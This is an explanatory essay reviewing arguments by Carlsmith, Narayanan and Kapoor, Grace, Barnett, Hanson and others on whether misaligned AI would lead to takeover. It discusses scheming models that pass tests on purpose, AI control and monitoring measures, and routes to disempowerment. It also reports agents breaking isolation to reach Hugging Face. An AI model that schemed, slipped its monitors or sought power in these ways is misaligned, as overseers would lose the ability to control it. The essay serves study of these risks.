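# Sceptics who accept that AI may form misaligned goals but doubt that catastrophe follows

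## The argument for catastrophe and the steps these sceptics doubt

For well over a decade, some researchers have argued that advanced AI systems could permanently take control of the future away from people, even if nobody builds a malicious one. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a large network of numbers until its outputs score well on examples or tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. This training may give the system aims that nobody chose, and a capable enough system may then find that power over people would help it achieve them.

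The argument for catastrophe starts from the claim that training will probably produce misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. For catastrophe to follow, such a system must also seek power and succeed, and the harm must last. Some critics reject the claim about training, while others grant it, at least for the sake of argument, but think a later step fails.

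### Six premises

A widely used version of the chain comes from Joe Carlsmith, who wrote it while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about what will be true by 2070. In plain words, and with the short labels from his later post *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, they are:

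1. *Timelines.* It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (scientific research, military strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what power over people would do for them.
2. *Incentives.* There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
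4. *High-impact failures.* Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. *Disempowerment.* Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe.* That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The trillion-dollar threshold in the fourth premise describes a disaster that the world would survive, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Disempowerment, in which nearly all people permanently lose control over their future, is far worse, though it need not involve anyone's death. The sixth premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. This is a separate premise because someone who accepted the others might still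 expect the AI systems in charge to create a good future. Carlsmith worries about a loss of control that people did not choose, and he leaves open that they might one day choose to share power with AI systems.

From the second premise on, each probability is conditional: it is the probability that the premise is true if all the earlier ones are. Multiplying the six gives the probability of the whole chain:

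P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The conditions matter most for the later premises. A forecaster who puts a number on the fifth premise must assume that alignment has proved hard and that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The number is the probability that AI disempowers humanity given those conditions, not the overall probability.

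Two people can also reach the same overall probability of catastrophe for different reasons. Suppose one assigns 5% to alignment difficulty and 60% to disempowerment, the other assigns 60% and 5%, and they agree on the other steps. The first thinks developers will mostly build systems that don't seek power. The second thinks developers will often fail to do this, but that society will keep the resulting systems from disempowering humanity.

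Carlsmith acknowledges some weaknesses of the method. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat linked events as independent. They also avoid very high probabilities, so a longer list of premises tends to give a lower product. The product is also only a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one premise were false. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

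### From a wrong goal to a bid for power

The claim that AI may be misaligned is modest on its own. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes two ways in which training can produce misalignment. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from what they meant. OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent earned the most points by driving in circles, crashing and setting itself on fire, so it did that instead of finishing the race. In goal misgeneralisation, a system acquires a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves.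 In environments with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

An AI with a misaligned goal, such as collecting keys, can be harmless. Thorstad points out that even a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned.

The argument links misaligned goals to catastrophe through instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess can both use more computing power, and neither can achieve its goal once it is switched off. One objection is that most people also have goals but don't especially seek power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much effort it takes to gain power. Few people think it worth devoting their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most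 would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate under the phrase "instrumental convergence". The first is that power is useful for many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue power, which does not follow from the first because an agent usually cares about several things at once. The third, which is much stronger, is that these agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and evidence that power is useful does not establish it.

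Much of the dispute is therefore about how easily an AI could get power. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for one actor to dominate all others combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith explains how heavily the older literature relies on the assumption that an AI would have such a lead. A system that had one would risk almost nothing by attempting a takeover and could choose among many routes, so even a slight preference for ruling the world would be enough to make it try. Without the lead, the decision depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, what the system would lose by failing, what it would have to do along the way, and how well its goals would fare if it simply behaved. Carlsmith concedes that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous"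 in some of his earlier work.

His six premises do not require a decisive strategic advantage, though. Many systems could each take some power and together disempower humanity, so the fifth premise could be true even if no single AI became dominant.

### Where the chain might break

Sceptics who accept that training may produce misaligned goals dispute the rest of the argument at three main points. Some hold that a misaligned system would lack the power to take over. They argue that intelligence alone does not supply the money, factories, labour and time that a takeover would need.

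Others expect companies, courts, governments and other AI systems to be strong enough to stop a misaligned system's bid for power.

The remaining doubt is about the goals. A system could have a goal its makers never intended, but that goal could be limited enough to give the system no reason to disempower people.

These doubts support one another in Carlsmith's later framework, because a system with a modest goal and poor odds of success has two reasons not to seek power.

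### The case against the training step

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute an earlier step in the argument. Pope was a doctoral student in computer science when Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reported his estimate that "pure AI doom" has a probability below 1%. Their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, mainly because of the control developers have over a model's goals.

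Pope and Belrose, quoted in Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, compare controlling an AI to raising a child. Parents can only influence a child's brain from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably decent. AI developers can do far more. They can inspect and change every number in the network, control everything the system perceives, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment exactly. They can also use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's numbers to improve its score. If a model were secretly planning to kill its makers, Pope and Belrose argue, gradient descent would take apart the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it to improve performance.

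The access is real, but it is less clear whether it amounts to control. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a short reply, stresses the gap between having a network's numbers and understanding what goes on inside it. Byrnes objects that the essay assumes future AI will resemble today's language models. He expects the most powerful systems to work more like brains, which go on learning while they think, and he notes that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He adds that an easy method of control would help only if everybody used it. He thinks some people would still build systems that single-mindedly pursue an outcome, for profit or to see what happens, so he would expect a takeover even if such a method existed. This last point is about competition and defence, which belong to the later steps.

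The point about gradient descent has a further gap, because a secret plan need not lower a model's score. A model that wanted to reach deployment to pursue its own ends would have good reason to perform well in training. Researchers call this scheming, and Carlsmith has offered a counting argument for expecting it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general pattern, which is that if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, whereas a model that scores well because it is honestly doing the task needs a fairly specific goal, so there are "more" schemers that training could produce.

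Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of inputs. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the other sums wrong, so by counting, the network should have been useless on new problems, but it was not. Networks that fail in this way are possible, and Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some, with near-perfect scores on their training data and scores close to chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that got 98.5% of new cases right.

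Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that gives every outcome equal probability when nothing favours any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI contains a separate "goal slot" that training could fill with any goal. They see talk of goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, so in their view a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals for practical purposes.

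The parody succeeds against any argument that infers the likelihood of getting a schemer from the number of possible schemers. It does not apply to the boat or the key collector, where training did produce an unintended goal and nobody had to count possibilities to find it. Thorstad thinks such systems are too simple to tell us much about a model trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge. That is a good reason to doubt that advanced systems would have monstrous goals, but a weaker reason to think their goals would be exactly what the developers intended.

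### Which step a doubt belongs to

Counting how many critics doubt each step requires a rule for assigning each doubt to a step, and published versions of the argument differ on where the same doubt belongs.

In Carlsmith's full wording, the third premise concerns systems that seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, so it combines forming a wrong goal with seeking power because of that goal. He gives an example of the first without the second. The designers of an AI that runs an electrical grid want it to supply two towns, but during certain storms it sends electricity to only one of them. The system is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it does not hack into other computers or resist when people try to take it off the grid. If nearly all misaligned systems were like this one, alignment in the sense of the third premise would be easy, however common wrong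 goals were. A critic who expected this would accept the training step in full but still have to give "alignment difficulty" a low probability, so a table of forecasts would not distinguish this critic from Belrose and Pope.

In Carlsmith's abstract, which is worded more loosely than his full text, the third premise contrasts aligned systems with misaligned ones, and power-seeking first appears in the fourth. Thorstad uses the looser wording, under which the critic who expects mundane goals doubts the fourth premise. He also notes that leading arguments for both premises appeal to instrumental convergence, so an objection to that idea applies to the arguments for both. Hadshar likewise treats misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims, but warns that her claims are not identical to Carlsmith's premises.

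Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the argument into three parts: superhuman systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be bad, and bad goals will lead to a bad future. "Bad" here means about as bad as an empty universe, so Grace treats short-term goals and small departures from human values as objections to the second part. This division places those doubts closer to the training step, although the critic's opinion about training has not changed.

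Confidence in checks can also affect how someone judges the third premise. Carlsmith counts a system as aligned in practice, with respect to power-seeking, if it never makes a misaligned bid for power in the circumstances it actually meets. Those circumstances include monitoring and incentives, so a system that would seize power given the chance, but never tries because other systems are watching, counts as aligned in this sense.

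Splitting the third premise resolves most of these cases. The training step then covers only whether training produces unintended goals. The wish for power becomes a later step, and the critic who expects mundane goals doubts that one. A few arguments are still hard to place. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that searches for the surgical plan least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that even with a very powerful search, the system would not start blackmailing the administrators. It would produce odd plans that exploit errors in its own scoring, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope are two of the clearest opponents of the training step, but here they doubt what follows from a badly chosen objective.

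## Arguments that a misaligned system would lack the power to take over

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that AI systems can become very capable without becoming very powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools.

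### Keeping power away from capable systems

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In their account of how disaster could happen, growing capability gives AI systems more power, and growing power leads to a loss of human control. People could intervene at either step. Those who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to assume that nobody can stop such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, to keep it from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can't rely on alignment but can withhold power from AI systems.

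Narayanan and Kapoor distrust alignment mainly because of misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. A marketing department may ask a model for a persuasive email, and so may somebody planning a phishing attack, which uses fraudulent emails to steal passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be "downstream" of the model, in email filters, browser protections and staff training. They expect the same defences to help against a misaligned system.

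They also doubt that the crudest kinds of misalignment would survive commercial testing. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. This is a good answer to the worry about an AI that takes its instructions too literally, but a weaker answer to scheming, because a scheming AI would pass the early tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers already test for it and that better AI also makes it easier to detect.

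Human approval of every action is an obvious way to keep control, but they give it only a small role. It removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer methods that other branches of engineering already use:

- *Audits* test how well a system meets its stated goals, before deployment and at intervals afterwards.
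- *Monitoring* tracks a system while it runs and alerts a person when its behaviour departs from what its operators expect.
- *Fail-safes* put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and *circuit breakers* halt it when it crosses a set threshold. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
- *Least privilege*, a principle from computer security, gives each system only the access its task requires. Software that schedules deliveries, for example, has no need for the company's bank passwords.

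Narayanan and Kapoor would also make important actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. Least privilege fits their argument especially well, because it limits what a system can do even if nobody knows what its goals are. But it has to be enforced. The evaluator METR found that in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

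Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to give companies much of their incentive to control AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety culture and took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently because harms were hard to trace to particular products, so neither customers nor regulators put much pressure on the companies. Market pressure could fail in the same way with a misaligned system whose effects were slow or hard to trace.

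### How quickly organisations hand over authority

Their case also depends on AI being adopted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from adoption, when people change how they work. Inventions can arrive quickly, but adoption takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it, and nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first power station and a visible effect on productivity.

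AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in ways their makers miss. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

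The most direct reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

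These figures show that use can spread quickly, but using an AI system does not mean giving it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can still ignore the answer. The AI Futures Project makes a stronger argument when it names AI companies, governments and armed forces as the adopters that matter most for a takeover. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. In the group's scenario, AI speeds up AI research inside these companies, and capabilities jump before hospitals or courts have changed much.

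Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is reasonable for an essay on technology policy, but it leaves a large gap in an argument about power. Armed forces control weapons that would be very useful to a hostile system, and competition with a rival army could push them to give a system authority before testing it properly.

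### Control against a much stronger opponent

The AI Futures Project agrees that audits, monitoring and access limits are useful while AI systems are close to human level. In its scenario, a mediocre control system gives humanity enough time to survive. But the project doubts that such measures would work against a system far more capable than the people running them.

To explain why, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides the world's hackers into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will protect you from everyone else, but Mossad will get your data if it wants to. Intelligence agencies face opponents as capable as Mossad, so they protect their computers and also try to make sure their own employees aren't working for the other side. The project wants AI developers to do the same and avoid creating a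 system that wants to harm them.

The analogy explains why control might fail, but it assumes that the AI has a large advantage. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, a misaligned AI would be more like an ordinary hacker. The two sides could agree entirely about computer security and still disagree about the risk, because their main disagreement is over how much more capable AI can become than people with AI tools.

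Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until better measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different in their view, because no measurement today could tell us whether it will happen.

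The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are uncertain in much the same way. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower and another quarter put it at 40% or higher, and new facts about a leader's plans could change those numbers. It adds that in early 2020 many people dismissed a global pandemic as too speculative. I think (the distinction aside) 

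that the reply is right about policy: a risk that might turn out to be zero can still justify precautions while the question is open, as the asteroid did.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in November 2026 with Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI a transformative technology and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They now treat alignment as one part of a "broad portfolio of defenses", and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part.

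They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which the AI Futures Project sees as the main route to a large capability lead. Kapoor and colleagues think progress has been rapid on tasks where success is easy to verify and much slower on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, which should make this part of the dispute easier to judge.

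### Is there a ceiling near human level?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can far surpass people at only a few real-world cognitive tasks, as it has at chess. In many others, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already close to that limit. In April 2025 they made the testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

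A system planning a takeover would have to anticipate how governments would respond, and would probably need human help.

The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to be at human level. It suggests that people in 1980 would have put the limit at the skill of professional pundits. Philip Tetlock's research later identified superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Better ways of combining forecasts then improved on individual superforecasters.

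AI forecasters have improved a great deal since the prediction. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters with the ten best bots, and the professionals won by about 20 points on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup with about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections and whether the US will attack Iran. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the top two places in one of the 2026 cups and an AI from the company Preseen came third. The article describes people and AI systems as statistically tied, and reports that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

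Another comparison comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a statistical extrapolation to compare newer models with superforecasters, whose predictions the institute last collected in 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this measures improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, though it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where people and AI systems competed at the same time.

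These results don't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Rough parity with the best human forecasters isn't meaningful outperformance, and luck can greatly affect the results of a cup with about fifty questions. The contests also include questions outside geopolitics, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. But the results do rule out the idea that AI would stay well behind trained people. If there is a ceiling near human level, the bots' scores should now level off, whereas the AI Futures Project would expect them to pull ahead. Both sides would expect a tie at some point, as happened in 2026, so the next few rounds will be more informative than the last few.

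Even if bots only ever matched professional forecasters, that might not be very reassuring. A team of ten professionals can study only so many questions, while a company can run many copies of a bot at once. An AI could gain an advantage by making forecasts of ordinary professional quality about thousands of people and organisations.

The persuasion prediction is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier evaluation in which a model tried to change people's beliefs, when they had nothing to lose by changing them, or to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so success there is weak evidence that a model could talk someone into doing something dangerous. A proper test would have to expose participants to real loss, which is difficult to do ethically.

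Even if the prediction is true, an AI could still gain power. An AI with access to money could pay people for tasks that looked harmless, and they would be acting in what they believed were their own interests. It would also need to persuade only a few people with useful access, not the average person.

### Intelligence and the power of societies

Grace questions the argument, often used to introduce the case for AI risk, that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent and that something more intelligent would therefore dominate humans. Grace thinks this misidentifies the source of human power. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that earlier people accumulated and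 from millions of others who trade and cooperate with him.

Grace argues that an AI somewhat smarter than any person would resemble a modern genius more than a rival civilisation. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that one such AI might speed up a research project considerably but should not be expected to invent better weapons than an entire society.

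The AI's gains from its work would also depend on its place in society. If people own it, they receive the income. It may lack the right to hold property or sign contracts, and people may refuse to trust it because they can't verify its goals. Grace notes that intelligence has not outweighed such disadvantages among humans, since people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

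A related argument is that AI agents would compete with people using the latest AI tools, rather than with the unaided people critics often compare them to. Grace observes that an AI artist from 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 using an image generator. Agents have an advantage in quick exchanges, where a person loses time consulting the tool. The delay hardly matters for a large, one-off decision such as choosing a mortgage, when a person can take a minute to find a calculator.

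The comparison with people who use AI tools works best when the person still contributes something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a human paired with a machine can hardly do better than accept its moves. If military planning or computer security became like chess in this respect, people with AI tools could keep up only by letting the tools decide, which would give up the control that the comparison was meant to show they could keep.

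Grace also points out that competitive tasks often leave a lot of room above human level, because success depends on outdoing the opponent. Even if election forecasting has a ceiling near the level of a good human team, an AI might still be much better than humans at finding a flaw in a rival's computer network before the rival repairs it.

### Many systems instead of one genius

The comparison with von Neumann assumes one AI, or a few. Once a model has been trained, its developer can run many copies if there are enough computers. Millions of human-level systems, working quickly and sharing what they learn, would have some of the advantages that Grace attributes to societies. They could divide up research, specialise and build on one another's work without any single copy being a genius.

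Grace acknowledges that a group of AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but a group as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Grace also thinks AI systems may absorb human knowledge and coordinate with one another better than people do. The argument that human power is collective is therefore much less reassuring about a large population of AI systems than about a lone one.

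A large population of AI systems would not be enough on its own for a takeover. Grace also asks how much of the systems' work is directed at their own goals, and how much of that at taking power. A million copies that spend their time answering customers' emails are not working towards a takeover. The copies would also have to cooperate against people, and some might report the others instead.

The risk of takeover also depends on how quickly AI takes over the world's thinking. Grace imagines a slow transition in which AI does a tiny share of that thinking at first and most of it only after several decades, by which time people have plenty of experience with AI systems that try to grab power. The AI Futures Project expects a much faster change, beginning inside AI companies. Grace's argument is a good reason to doubt that the first slightly superhuman system would take over, but it is much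 less relevant to what happens once such systems do most of the work.

### Would failed attempts come first?

Some sceptics combine capability with motive by asking two questions about an AI system: does it seek to take over, and could it succeed?

| | Could not take over | Could take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not seek to take over** | Flawed tool: accidents and misuse, but no takeover | Friendly superman: great benefits, with some risk of mistakes |
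| **Seeks to take over** | Warning shot: an attempt fails and people respond | Human extinction or enslavement |

Only the bottom-right box is an existential catastrophe. The sceptics who use this division expect systems to stay out of it for a long time, because defeating all of humanity is extremely hard. They argue that any plan to do it would include steps that an AI could not work out in advance by thinking alone. For instance, an AI designing a new biological weapon or microscopic machine would need to run experiments, which take time, sometimes fail and may attract attention. These sceptics also expect AI to have flaws, because complex software and human minds both do, especially at tasks outside its training.

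These sceptics place a lot of hope in warning shots, which are visible but survivable AI failures that could prompt people to respond. Suppose that only one system in a billion could take over, but many more had that goal. Some of them would probably try too early and fail. Governments would then tighten security and fund safety research, which would make takeover harder for the next system.

One reply is that companies have commercial reasons to train AI in many of the skills a takeover would need, including strategic planning, persuasion, computer security and the management of large organisations. Another is that even if today's systems can't take over, developers will build more capable ones. The sceptics answer that defences will improve too, so the outcome depends on whether AI or the defences against it improve faster.

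Their example assumes the point in dispute, which is that extra monitoring cancels out extra capability and so keeps the chance that a system could take over at one in a billion. Warning shots also depend on systems misjudging their chances or acting under time pressure. A system that correctly predicted it would fail would have reason to wait, and people might learn nothing from it until it was strong enough to succeed.

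### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

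They examined three methods:

- *Nuclear war.* A government might put AI into its chain of command, an AI might deceive leaders into launching, or it might gain unauthorised control of weapons. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, people are too numerous and dispersed for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.
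- *Engineered diseases.* A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not rule extinction out.
- *Deliberate heating of the planet.* Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise the manufacturing and hide it from international monitoring.

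In every scenario the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

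The findings are less reassuring than the summary that extinction would be "very hard". As quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls the heating scenario "a true extinction threat" that might falsify the team's hypothesis, although the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute to it. They also note that an attacker could combine methods, such as using nuclear weapons against groups that had survived a pandemic. Their difficulty estimates therefore cover each method separately, and a combined attack might need less from each.

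### Why disempowerment is a different question

Proving that AI could never kill everyone would not refute Carlsmith's fifth premise, because people can lose power without dying. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that each need their own argument.

Several of the obstacles in the RAND study do not apply to an AI that wants to control people rather than kill them all. It would not have to hunt down isolated communities, and it could leave enough people alive to run the power stations and data centres. A country can surrender after losing a small fraction of its people. The Netherlands, with a population of about nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Germany also had an invading army, and an AI would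 need some comparable source of force or leverage.

RAND's team assumed that an AI would have to hide its work from people who could still stop it. But an AI that had already secured control would have much less need for secrecy and could take as long as it liked. Extinction might then follow as a side effect of some other goal, such as using land and energy for its own projects.

People could also lose control without an attack. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a mathematical model he built with Alvin Moon, a mathematician who also worked on the extinction study. The model applies social choice theory, which studies how groups make decisions, to groups that include AI systems. Automation can remove people from decisions, or AI systems can in effect become voting members. The subtlest route is "agenda control", where people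 still vote but AI has chosen their options, and they wouldn't know what it had left out.

Boudreaux argues that such a loss might be permanent because the AI systems in charge might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over from them, and removing AI from thousands of institutions would be costly and complicated. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power can be withheld, because people might give it away through many small decisions to delegate, each of them reasonable.

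It also differs from the argument about misaligned systems seizing power, since AI could gain influence this way without seeking it. Delegation by itself does not amount to disempowerment either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement.

Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks each system controls. Those measurements would also test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. If the people in those jobs had only seconds to review each decision and almost never overruled the system, they would have little control over it.

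## Arguments that other AIs and institutions would hold a misaligned system in check

If organisations keep delegating decisions to AI, there will be a great many AI systems with different owners and jobs. Some sceptics find this reassuring, because a misaligned system that wanted power would have to overcome the other systems as well as the people. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, accepts that AI systems may end up with goals very different from ours, and that a weak system would have reason to hide them. But he doubts the usual prediction that one system or a unified group will then gain a decisive strategic advantage, strike suddenly and run the world for its own ends.

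### Rivals, and the rewards of obeying the law

Barnett argues from how people, companies and countries share power today. A few hold far more than the rest, but one party rarely holds as much as 80% of the total. He therefore doubts that a single AI could overpower everyone else, including other AI systems of similar ability. This comparison is only a starting point, because AI systems are easy to copy, which could concentrate power more than money or armies have.

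Many people who worry about takeover expect AI systems to unite, perhaps by merging into one agent. Barnett replies that today's systems cannot merge and that their ability to cooperate should improve gradually, so people would see power becoming concentrated while they could still respond. He expects people to hand over control of the world while AI systems cooperate only modestly better than humans. He thinks that if perfectly united AIs ever became a problem, our smarter descendants would be the ones to deal with it.

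He also argues that an AI able to win a war might not want one. War could gain it everything, but would use up resources and might end in defeat. The AI could instead get rich within the law and buy what it wants. He thinks human weakness adds little reason to attack, because an opponent who is easy to beat is also no threat. That holds if the AI cares only about threats, but it could also want people's land, power stations and computers, however harmless their owners were.

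Barnett instead describes a future in which AI systems trade and compromise under laws descended from ours. People would keep legal rights and perhaps a lot of wealth, even if they became "relatively powerless" compared with the AIs. He puts the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thinks it may be much higher in the very long run. People who kept their houses and pensions but had almost no say in the future might still count as disempowered in Carlsmith's sense. If so, Barnett in effect accepts something close to the fifth premise but denies the sixth, that losing control would be a catastrophe.

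### Hanson's case for law over shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument many years earlier in *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias. He suggests that someone choosing a country to retire to would want low prices, people they liked and laws that protected them from theft, and wouldn't look up what its inhabitants think about morality. Hanson thinks humans will be like retirees once machines are vastly more capable. They will have few skills to sell, but they could live comfortably on what they own if the machines respect property. His argument depends on the machines using the same law to keep the peace with people as they use among themselves.

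In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AIs, each with capable competitors. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects market pressure to make suppliers careful, since they and their customers suffer most of the harm when an AI misbehaves. He thinks the worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a company's owners, which hurt those involved but usually not the rest of the world. Where outsiders might suffer more than the organisation responsible, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. These remedies depend on courts and insurers surviving the disaster, so they wouldn't work for an existential catastrophe.

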